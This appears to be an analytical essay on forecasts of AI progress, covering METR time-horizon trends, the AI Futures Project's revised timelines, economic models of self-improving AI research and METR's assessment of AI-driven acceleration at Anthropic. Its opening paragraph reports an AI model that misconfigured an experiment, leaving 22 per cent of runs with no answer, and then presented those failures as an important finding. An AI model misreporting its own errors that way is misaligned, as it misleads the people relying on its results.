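The requirements that remain after a score of 65 per cent may be the hardest, so the score does not mean that automation is two-thirds complete. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22 per cent of runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Before using any of the results, an employer would need someone who understands the experiment to find this error.

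Epoch AI's test uses a different threshold from METR's. It asks whether the output is good enough to use without corrections, and a model can improve for a long time before reaching that standard. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Removing tasks once models master them keeps the test informative about current weaknesses, but the average score then understates how much of the original work AI can do. A count of the tasks removed each year would show progress towards automation more clearly.

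### Has the curve started to bend?

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted S-curves to METR's data in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* and argued that growth would soon level off. They believed the data already contradicted METR's claim that there was no sign of an inflection point. In a more detailed model, they separated the abilities of basic language models from the gains due to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The inflection point for basic models fell just after OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. They projected that reasoning would soon reach its own inflection point and that horizons would then plateau unless there was another breakthrough of similar size.

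Later results count against the simplest version of this forecast. If the horizon had passed its inflection point, which is at half the ceiling, by early February 2026, it could at most double after that. The best model at the time, GPT-5.2, had a horizon of about six hours, so the ceiling would be no more than about 12 hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours that month, and Mythos Preview reached about 16 in the spring. The measurements are noisy, and either estimate alone could be too high, but Todd's inferred 35 hours is almost three times the ceiling, and results on METR's longer tasks have not shown the general plateau that the curve requires.

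The version with two curves is harder to reject, because an inflection point in the near future allows growth to continue for a while. On a logistic curve, the doubling time at the inflection point is twice its initial length. METR's reported doubling time rose from 89 days for models since 2024 to 110 days in the November update. This 21-day increase is very weak evidence of a slowdown, because the two figures come from different sets of tasks, and changing the tasks had already moved the estimate by about 20 days in January. If the slowdown were real and followed a logistic curve, horizons would have reached about a fifth of their ceiling, and the inflection point would be about six months away.

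METR's original paper preferred an exponential because it had only 12 frontier models to fit, and a straight line on a logarithmic scale already explained at least 96 per cent of the variation with two constants. A curve with more constants would probably fit noise. Ge, Bastani and Bastani acknowledge that, for this reason, their better fit is not a rigorous comparison. The METR paper adds that without signs of levelling off it is essentially impossible to predict when a plateau will come. The lack of such signs means that METR's fit did not ignore a visible plateau, but it does not show that the trend will last until horizons reach a month or a year.

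Growth could also slow without levelling off. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January update, attributes the faster trend since 2024 to the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning. Raising its share of a computing budget from 1 per cent to 50 multiplies the computing power used for it by 50, but developers can do this only once. Further growth then has to come from larger budgets or better methods. The post predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. A doubling time of 3.6 months in November suggests that this had not happened yet. If the horizon kept doubling every 110 days until it reached a working month in May 2027, and then returned to the old rate of doubling every 196 days, it would reach a working year in April 2029 instead of June 2028.

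## The AI Futures Project's forecasts and their revisions

The AI Futures Project has published some of the best-known forecasts based on METR's trend, and has changed its dates four times since April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo founded the group after leaving OpenAI in 2024. Its first forecast accompanied *AI 2027*, a story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and becomes superintelligent around the end of that year. The group considered this plausible but faster than its median expectation. While the group was writing the story, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028. *Introducing AI 2027*, the launch post on Astral Codex Ten by Scott Alexander, who helped write the story, is subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

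The project's dates refer to several milestones, which news reports often confuse:

- A **superhuman coder** can do any coding task that an AI company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply.
- An **automated coder** is a slightly lower bar. A company that had one would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software.
- A company with a **superhuman AI researcher** would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.
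- A **top-expert-dominating AI** is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

### The 2025 model

The timelines model behind *AI 2027*, which had two versions, forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-wrote the timelines forecast, expected a later arrival than the project's own staff did.

The first method extended METR's time horizons to the length of task that a superhuman coder would need to complete. The forecasters had to guess this length and how the doubling time would change. They gave some weight to a constant doubling time and a good deal to each doubling taking 10 per cent less time than the last.

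The second version started from a METR benchmark of short research-engineering problems and estimated when AI would match the best people on it. It then added time for each remaining gap between the benchmark and real work, such as handling much larger bodies of code, working without an automatic score and running several projects at once. This addressed the objection that benchmark tasks are too tidy, but the forecasters had little data on how long any gap would take to close and relied mostly on judgement. Both versions assumed that AI would speed up research before it could fully automate coding.

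### Why shrinking doublings reach infinity

Suppose the first doubling takes a time D and each later one takes 10 per cent less. The time needed for n doublings is

D × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 10D × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ approaches zero, so the total never exceeds 10D. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon passes every finite length within 45 months. The curve has the same form as the 1960 population equation, K/(t₀ − t)^k, but k is about 6.6 instead of 1.

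The table shows how long the horizon takes to grow from various starting points to 2,000 hours, or one working year, if the first doubling takes 4.5 months.

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 11.0 | 49 months | 31 months |
| 15 minutes | 13.0 | 58 months | 34 months |
| 1 minute | 16.9 | 76 months | 37 months |
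| 1 second | 22.8 | 103 months | 41 months |
| 1 microsecond | 42.7 | 192 months | 45 months |

If each doubling in the length of tasks an AI can do takes less time than the last, the starting length has little effect on the forecast. An AI limited to microsecond tasks would reach tasks lasting a working year just 14 months later than one that started with hour-long tasks. With a constant doubling time, the gap would be almost 12 years. The choice of threshold also matters little when doubling times shrink. An AI that starts at an hour reaches a thousand working years after 40 months, only nine months after it reaches one working year.

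In a 2025 critique, the pseudonymous writer titotal argued mainly that the shape of the curve nearly fixes the date, whatever the starting data, so METR's measurements of current models influence the forecast much less than they seem to. titotal also thought there was too little evidence for the curve itself.

The AI Futures Project accepted some of titotal's criticisms of the model but defended its assumption that the doubling time shrinks. It pointed out that horizons had grown faster since 2024 than before, and argued that going from one-year tasks to two-year tasks probably requires fewer new skills than going from one-day tasks to two-day tasks. It also argued that if AI eventually beats people at tasks of every length, its horizon becomes infinite, which exponential growth can't produce in a finite time.

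The last argument is a good reason to expect the horizon to grow faster than exponentially at some point. But it does not show that this has already begun or that 10 per cent is the right figure, and the date depends heavily on that figure. The horizon would become infinite after 45 months if each doubling took 10 per cent less time than the last, after 90 months if each took 5 per cent less, and after 30 months if each took 15 per cent less.

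### Four revisions

The table gives the medians of Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, a forecaster who has worked on every version of the model. In the first row, Kokotajlo's 2028 was for the intelligence explosion, while Lifland's 2030 was for a superhuman coder.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion / superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 | |
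| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | A new model with less AI speedup before coding is fully automated |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods based on programmers' speed and company revenue |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 | METR's estimate of AI-driven acceleration at Anthropic |

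The forecast moved later at the end of 2025 largely because the model changed. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the new model predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one, in significant part because the project expected less help from AI in the meantime. Horizons now depended on effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, instead of directly on the date. Users could also set on the model's website how much easier or harder each doubling becomes, which at least made the assumption titotal had criticised easy to see and change.

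The authors' own medians had moved by about two years, but news reports made the delay look larger. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), relaying a Guardian article, reports a shift from 2027 to the early 2030s for autonomous coding, with superintelligence in 2034. The reported shift is the difference between the date in the story and the output of a model. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, published in January 2026, separates model outputs from what it calls all-things-considered forecasts, which include the authors' adjustments. In April 2025, Lifland's version of the model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but he moved the date to 2030 because he suspected mistakes he had not yet found.

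By April 2026 both medians had moved earlier by more than a year. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives several reasons, including METR's new task set and strong results from recent models. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80 per cent horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change alone moves his forecast about six months earlier.

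A rough calculation shows that Kokotajlo's median date still required growth to speed up. The longest 80 per cent horizon in April 2026 was 1.5 hours, and it would have to double 10.4 times to reach a working year. If every doubling took four months, that would take until September 2029. If the first took four months and each later one took 10 per cent less time than the one before, it would take until June 2028, which matches his median. The project's model is more complicated than this.

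### From task length to programmers' speed

In August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reduced the weight they gave to time horizons. They noted that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They added that people disagree strongly about how far growth will exceed an exponential, which can lead to vastly different predictions. titotal had made much the same objection a year earlier.

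Their preferred measure became coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the simplest version of the method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess over 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19:

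5 months × log₂(19/1) = 21 months, or May 2028

Changing one estimate at a time shows which of them matter most.

| Estimates used | Automated coder |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's three estimates | May 2028 |
| Automated coder needs an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |
| Uplift minus 1 doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Present uplift is 4 | September 2027 |
| Present uplift is 1.2 | May 2029 |
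| Present uplift is 1.04 | April 2030 |

The threshold affects the forecast less than it did for task length, but the present uplift affects it a good deal, and estimates of that uplift varied widely. An internal survey at Anthropic in April 2026 gave an average of 4, though employees may overestimate how much AI helps them. A METR study found only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

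A third method extrapolated the revenue of the leading AI company. All three methods gave nearly the same date, which struck Kokotajlo and made him somewhat more confident. Their agreement is fairly weak evidence, because he chose the inputs to all three and already had a date in mind. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges in a footnote that the authors may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, although they tried not to look at results while choosing inputs. Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before he chose his inputs.

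The dates remained uncertain. Lifland gave a 10 per cent chance of an automated coder by June 2027, but his 90 per cent date was October 2070. Kokotajlo's range was much narrower, from January 2027 to April 2030. Both forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government action to slow it. Earlier forecasts had been unclear about this assumption, so small changes between the older and later dates may partly reflect a difference in what was being forecast.

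### Grading the scenario

*AI 2027* describes events month by month, so the AI Futures Project can also compare its pace with reality. When the group graded its predictions for 2025, it found that the world was moving at about 65 per cent of the story's speed. The story has a superhuman coder in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the story's speed, that would take about 35 months, which moves the date to March 2028.

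By August 2026 the estimate was 70 to 90 per cent, depending on which measures were included and how they were combined. Kokotajlo used 75 per cent, which he thought implied an automated coder in mid-2027. The same division gives about November 2027 for a superhuman coder, so he presumably placed the automated coder, which is an easier milestone, earlier in the scenario. At 60 per cent, he would have expected an automated coder in early 2028.

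The combined figure hides large differences between measures. Second Thoughts, a newsletter, objected that the 65 per cent came mainly from benchmark scores and data-centre construction. Uplift, which bears most directly on whether AI is speeding up its own development, was only 17 per cent of what the story had predicted, on the project's own estimate. Revenue was at 80 per cent, and one of the project's authors replied that it had since overtaken the prediction. Revenue is better evidence of usefulness than a benchmark score, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company sets aside for customers. By the project's August grading, its biggest error concerned public attention to AI. The survey it had chosen to track this showed no rise, though the authors wondered whether they should have picked a better measure.

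Some predictions about politics and security also failed. In the story's account of mid-2026, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects, and the leading American company can keep out major criminal hacking groups. The authors judged that neither had happened. In the story, the best Chinese models trail the leaders by roughly six months, which the authors thought was about right because benchmark scores suggested a gap of about four months.

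Dividing by a pace also assumes the pace stays constant. In the story, progress speeds up as AI does more of the research, so being slightly behind or ahead on that feedback could delay later events or bring them forward by more than a constant pace suggests.

### The return to 2027

In November METR estimated that AI was substantially speeding up progress at Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. This speedup came five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. All the authors now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. They also gave top-expert-dominating AI a 35 to 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028.

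The revision is larger than it looks in the table, because the new milestone is harder to reach than the one used in August. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, so his median moved from about the end of 2028 into 2027. Lifland's moved much further, because in August he had not expected even an automated coder until 2030.

The AI Futures Project used several methods. One extrapolated the recent growth in AI's research taste, its skill at choosing which experiments to run, and gave July or September 2027. Another extrapolated the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI performs and gave late 2027. Neither extrapolation included further acceleration in progress. Extrapolating employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. Several of these methods rely on Anthropic's data, so if Anthropic's recent progress was unusual or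 its records are misleading, they could all be wrong in the same direction.

They also ran their existing model and kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in these simulations was February 2027, three months later. When they also required a speedup of 1.2 in May, the median moved later, because progress in the remaining simulations had been accelerating more slowly.

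This filtering is legitimate if the model is right and only its settings are uncertain. But even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three authors', the August model gave less than a 4 per cent chance of so large a speedup. A result that improbable suggests that either the model or METR's estimate is wrong. If the model is wrong, the few simulations that match the estimate may do so for the wrong reasons, and there is little reason to trust their later dates. The authors looked for the mistake but reached no strong conclusion. Their overall forecasts are later than February, so they did not simply adopt the filtered result.

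### Sound updating or following the latest data?

Forecasters who use evidence well should still change their forecasts, sometimes by a lot. They should not be able to predict the direction of the next change, because if they could, they should already have made it. The project's dates moved later once and then earlier three times. Four changes are too few for a statistical test, but they fit two different criticisms.

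One interpretation of these revisions is that the forecasters overreact to new data. FutureSearch says their median dates moved later during 2025, towards its own more cautious position, and "snapped back" early in 2026. After nineteen months, Kokotajlo expects roughly what he expected when he began writing *AI 2027*. The December 2025 model had reduced the speedup from AI before full automation, and the November evidence then suggested that this speedup was much larger than the model allowed. The forecasters also lowered the required horizon because one new AI model was impressive, which looks like following the latest data, especially since that model had already raised the measured trend.

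The second criticism is that they reacted too slowly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thinks many people who changed their forecasts after METR's report should have done so months earlier, because AI companies were already describing the acceleration. He asks whether they are really so sensitive to the exact points on one graph. He agrees with the direction of the November revision but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, partly supports the criticism. He scored forecasts against the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, but that AI experts had underestimated it too.

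The project's best defence of its revisions is that it publishes its reasons and inputs, so others can check whether a change follows from the evidence. The evidence supports the April 2026 shift fairly well. METR's data showed faster growth, and a forecast that needs ten more doublings moves 15 months earlier when the doubling time falls from 5.5 months to 4. Lifland also departed from his own model's forecast in 2025 and, in August 2026, considered his later date the better forecast. The medians moved earlier even though the passage of time alone tends to push them later.

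The November revision is harder to justify in full. Suppose Lifland had given a superhuman AI researcher a 20 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2027, which fits his August forecast for the easier milestone. Moving to 55 per cent would require evidence that is about five times as likely if such a researcher arrives by then as if none does. A reliable measurement showing that AI had nearly doubled the pace of research could be strong enough. But METR gave a wide range for its estimate, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic withheld the most important evidence from the published version. The slow growth that Naam found in OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon is also evidence for a later arrival.

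The evidence therefore supports an earlier date than the authors gave in August, but it is less clear that 2027 is more likely than not. Their agreement adds little evidence, because they share a model and relied most heavily on the same report. Their case would be considerably stronger if AI's contribution to research kept rising at more than one company during the first half of 2027. If the contribution stayed near its November level, even the extrapolations that assume progress won't accelerate further would start to fail.

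## How strong self-improvement must be to sustain itself

The AI Futures Project's dates depend heavily on how much AI speeds up AI research. Economists have studied the same feedback by asking whether progress would keep accelerating if companies stopped adding staff and computing power. The answer shows whether AI research has passed the point where the explosion Good described could sustain itself, but it doesn't give a date.

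### When growth feeds itself

The standard model adapts one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain technological progress in general. Let S be software efficiency, which doubles when a developer can reach the same level of AI capability with half the computing power. Let R be research effort. Then

growth rate of S = a·R^λ·S^(−β)

where a is a constant. λ (lambda) measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress. It is usually at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as software improves.

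Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to S and

growth rate of S = constant × S^(λ − β)

If λ/β is above 1, the growth rate rises as software improves, so progress keeps accelerating without outside help. If λ/β equals 1, growth is exponential. If it is below 1, software still improves, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) states the condition using the exponent 1 + λ − β, which is the φ of the growth laws described earlier.

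Each doubling of S takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. With β = 1 and λ = 1.2, each takes about 87 per cent as long as the last. The doubling times therefore add up to a finite total, as they do in the AI Futures Project's 2025 model. Here the total is 1/(1 − 0.87), or about 7.7, times the first doubling time.

With β = 1 and λ = 0.8, each doubling takes about 15 per cent longer than the last, and the total time grows without limit. The table gives the time needed in multiples of the first doubling time.

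| Growth in software efficiency | λ/β = 1.2 | λ/β = 1 | λ/β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (1 doubling) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 32-fold (5 doublings) | 3.9 | 5 | 6.7 |
| 1,024-fold (10 doublings) | 5.8 | 10 | 20 |
| About a millionfold (20 doublings) | 7.2 | 20 | 101 |
| Infinite | 7.7 | never | never |

The ratio λ/β determines whether growth accelerates, and the difference between λ and β determines how quickly it does so. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, the ratio is still 1.2, but each doubling takes 93 per cent as long as the one before, and all the doublings together take about 15 times as long as the first.

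If efficiency triples each year, the first doubling takes 7.6 months, and in the λ = 1.2 case the formula reaches infinity after just under five years. By then the doublings would have become impossibly short, since the twentieth would already take only about two weeks. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that capability can reach infinity only if the time between AI generations shrinks towards zero. If developers need some minimum time to build and test each successor, capability can grow faster than any exponential but stays finite at every date.

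The model may also understate the feedback, because it counts only cheaper AI researchers. Research could make them more intelligent as well.

### What weakens the loop

AI does not yet do all the research, and some steps may continue to need people. Suppose AI does 90 per cent of the work, at first at human speed, and people do the rest at the same speed as before. Research can become at most ten times faster, however fast AI becomes. The self-improvement loop weakens well before that limit. If λ/β is 1.2, the loop falls below the critical point once AI does its share 1.8 times as fast as people did, which makes research as a whole only 1.7 times as fast.

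Computing power also limits self-improvement, because researchers need it to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training AI models. If labour's share of all research spending is also a third, and companies divide their budgets efficiently, doubling labour while leaving everything else fixed multiplies research effort by only 2^(1/3), an increase of 26 per cent. λ/β would then have to exceed 3 for growth to sustain itself. The limit is tighter if labour is a poor substitute for experiments. The paper cites only one attempt to measure this, and the result was inconclusive.

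Better algorithms may also be of little use without bigger computers. One study found that efficiency in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If better algorithms do depend on bigger computers, a company that stopped buying chips would get less from each new idea.

Additional AI researchers may just repeat each other's work, which would make λ small. Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that running many agents in parallel solves problems faster but helps much less with harder problems. He admits there is less experimental evidence than he would like. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* also predicts more repetition and wasted effort as developers add agents.

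Finally, the easy improvements run out. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples, and note that many observers think agents are only reaching the low-hanging fruit. Some gains are also limited, since a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. The whole system has the same limit if AI perfects one process but leaves unchanged another that uses half the computing power. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which progress speeds up further progress for a while and then slows.

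### Estimates of the return to research

Nobody has to measure λ and β separately to find their ratio. When S grows at a steady rate, R^λ·S^(−β) must be constant, so the growth in R has to offset the growth in S exactly. This gives

λ/β = growth rate of software efficiency / growth rate of research effort

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, use the term "returns to research and development" for the number of times efficiency doubles when research input doubles. The returns are 1 if efficiency doubles and 2 if it quadruples.

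Estimates of both growth rates vary. According to figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected, each year total staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold and the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. The table shows the value of λ/β that each estimate of efficiency growth implies if research effort doubled or tripled every year.

| Yearly growth in software efficiency | λ/β if effort doubles | λ/β if effort triples |
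|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pretraining, small models) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold (pretraining, largest models) | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 3-fold (pretraining) | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold (all of development) | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 10-fold (all of development) | 3.3 | 2.1 |

The results range from well below 1 to more than 3, so the historical record is not enough to determine whether fully automated research would accelerate. One reason for the uncertainty is that researchers usually infer software efficiency from the improvement in AI that extra computing power cannot explain, and since 2024 they have had little reliable information about how much computing power companies use to train their models. Some of the apparent progress in algorithms may also have come from better training data, which companies can buy.

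The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated a model of AI progress and concluded that ideas are probably getting harder to find. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) presents this as evidence against an explosion, but the finding shows only that β is above zero, and growth can still accelerate if λ is larger than β. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes a similar point about other industries, where each improvement has required more research over time. Progress can still speed up if the amount of research grows faster than the difficulty.

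### The 15 per cent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists, tried to measure the loop as it works today, with people still doing much of the research. They multiply three quantities:

loop strength = (λ/β) × (rise in research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points gained from better software)

ECI is the Epoch Capabilities Index, introduced earlier. The loop sustains itself if the product is above 1. Their calculation has four steps:

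1. They assume that software efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so λ/β is 1.
2. Across past models, a 2.7-fold increase in training computing power goes with a gain of about 6.5 ECI points. They assume that a 2.7-fold gain in software efficiency has the same effect.
3. The loop therefore reaches the critical point when each ECI point raises research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.
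4. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent per point.

On these figures the loop's strength is about 0.56, and it would have to be 1.8 times as strong to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough but is getting stronger. In a July note presenting the paper (METR 2026), two of them called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

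The fourth step is the most doubtful. The fourfold figure comes from a survey published with a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. They add that speeding up people's work raises total research effort by less than the speedup, because labour is only one input. The table shows how the result changes with other estimates, including the gains of 1.4 to 2 times found in a METR survey of technical workers.

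| Assumed gain over 16 ECI points | Gain per point | Loop strength | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All research 4 times as productive | 9% | 0.56 | 1.8 times |
| All research 2 times as productive | 4.4% | 0.28 | 3.6 times |
| Labour 4 times as productive, and a third of effort | 2.9% | 0.19 | 5.3 times |
| All research 1.4 times as productive | 2.1% | 0.14 | 7.3 times |

An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the recent gain would be 19 per cent per point, above the threshold. The best evidence would be a trial that measured how much faster teams work with a new model than with the one before it. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to run such trials.

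Cunningham and colleagues' calculation also leaves out the effect of revenue. Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips to train the next models. If each ECI point raised a company's revenue by about 7 per cent and its training compute grew in proportion, then by the paper's formula this revenue loop and a core loop of 0.56 would together just reach the critical point. They set the revenue loop aside because it is slower. It also faces obstacles outside the laboratory, and they cite at least 20 American data-centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition.

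### Naam's fivefold to tenfold gap

Later in September, Naam's *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* was more sceptical. Naam estimated that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which corresponds to a current strength of 0.1 to 0.2.

His argument begins with how little research AI can do unaided. Without help, OpenAI's agents completed only 86 per cent of its shortest research tasks, which take a person under 15 minutes. Fully autonomous research would require them to complete long chains of such tasks reliably. According to Anthropic's records, AI collaborated on or led more than 90 per cent of the company's research tasks but completed none entirely alone.

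Naam argues that each gain in capability produces a smaller increase in research speed, while further progress needs exponentially more computing power and money. Automating all the research would not remove these diminishing returns. He also saw no sign, as of September, that AI progress had accelerated.

The two conclusions differ less than they appear to. In the framework of Cunningham and colleagues, a strength of 0.1 to 0.2 means that a gain of 16 ECI points made research 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive. The lower rows of the table show that this is plausible if Anthropic's staff overestimated their gains, or if labour is only a third of research effort.

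Another method in the paper gives almost exactly Naam's range. It treats the rise in research effort per ECI point as 0.15 to 0.3 times the share of research spending used to run AI models. If that share is a tenth, the loop is five to ten times too weak, and it cannot reach the critical point until the share is at least half. Companies do not publish the share, so a tenth is only an illustration.

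Naam's figure is harder to defend as a description of fully automated research. If R were proportional to S, the loop's strength would be λ/β, and even the lowest estimate of that ratio given above is 0.4. The strength would be as low as 0.1 or 0.2 only if something else held research back, most probably a shortage of computing power for experiments.

### Which inputs have changed

The assumption that λ/β is 1 relies partly on efficiency estimates from 2024, before companies used AI agents heavily. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If such use made up 5 per cent of research spending and kept growing at that rate, research effort would grow 4.5-fold a year instead of threefold. Unless software efficiency also grew faster, λ/β would fall to about 0.73 and the threshold would rise from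 15 per cent to 21 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues mention OpenAI's figure but leave it out of their calculation because they do not know the spending shares.

Later evidence has most weakened Naam's claim that progress had not accelerated. In November METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were improving at about twice their earlier rate, and attributed most of the increase to AI. Epoch AI's public index still showed steady growth, so the evidence for acceleration comes mainly from one company's internal data. According to Mowshowitz, METR also found no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within a year, though it was not confident of this. That finding weakens the argument that computing power limits the self-improvement loop. Naam's evidence about unaided work has held up better, since his estimate of OpenAI's 80 per cent time horizon was still about 16 minutes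 in October.

An acceleration also makes λ/β harder to estimate. The formula divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, which gives the right answer only if efficiency grows at a steady rate.

### Faster progress below the critical point

AI can speed up research considerably without the loop sustaining itself. Let g₀ be the rate at which software would improve from growth in staff and chips alone, and let G be the strength of the loop. In the long run, AI adds G times whatever growth occurs, so the total growth rate g is

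g = g₀ + G·g, which gives g = g₀/(1 − G)

A loop with a strength G of 0.2 makes progress 1.25 times as fast, and one with a strength of 0.5 makes it twice as fast. But if the numbers of staff and chips stopped growing, g₀ would fall to zero and progress would gradually slow. Progress can continue at full speed without that growth only when G reaches 1.

A doubling of the pace of progress at Anthropic would therefore fit a loop of about half the critical strength, if AI caused all of the doubling and the effect had run its course. The loop could also be stronger, because even a loop above the critical point would pass through a period when progress was only twice as fast. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* deals with this by treating the initial speed-up from automated research separately from the returns to further research.

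Even a weak loop could have large effects if the initial speed-up were big. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Noahpinion, expects an automated researcher to do about 50 times as much work each week as a human one, because it thinks faster and never stops. Suppose AI replaced every researcher on those terms, with λ = 0.5 and β = 1. Progress would at first be about seven times as fast as before. Because λ/β is only 0.5, it would then slow, returning to its old pace once software had become 50 times more efficient. If efficiency had previously tripled each year, the speed-up would last about 19 months and bring as much progress as the previous three and a half years.

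## METR's measurement of AI-driven acceleration at Anthropic

METR estimates that the pace of AI progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled. It published its evidence on 5 November 2026 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Such evidence has to come from inside a company, because companies test new models and use them for research before anyone outside can.

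### Eleven weeks of access

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to their summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, Anthropic gave them measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power used in each area of training, benchmark scores for internal models, its own analyses of acceleration and its forecasts for future models. They also interviewed employees.

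Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the main findings with their ranges.

| Question | METR's estimate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster have scores on Anthropic's index risen since October 2025? | 1.9 times | 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| How much faster are capabilities improving than between March 2024 and October 2025? | About 2 times | 1.3 to 3 |
| How much of the acceleration is due to AI? | About 80% | Very uncertain |
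| Will bottlenecks stop progress in the next 12 months? | No significant ones seen | Low confidence |

The second estimate covers only well-specified tasks. Its range extends lower than the first's because it is an overall judgement that accounts for faults in the index as well as scatter in the scores.

Researchers at Anthropic told METR that they mostly use AI as an assistant. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised METR's view. METR thought that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, but that the pace of development could accelerate further by default. It also saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

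METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power and data. Its understanding of them changed several times during the assessment, so it had little confidence in its conclusion. A bottleneck could also slow progress considerably without stopping it.

### From a steeper line to an acceleration factor

Anthropic scores its models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. To measure acceleration, an analyst plots the best scores against time and fits one straight line up to a chosen date and another after it. If the first line rises by b₁ points a year and the second by b₂, then

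acceleration factor = b₂/b₁

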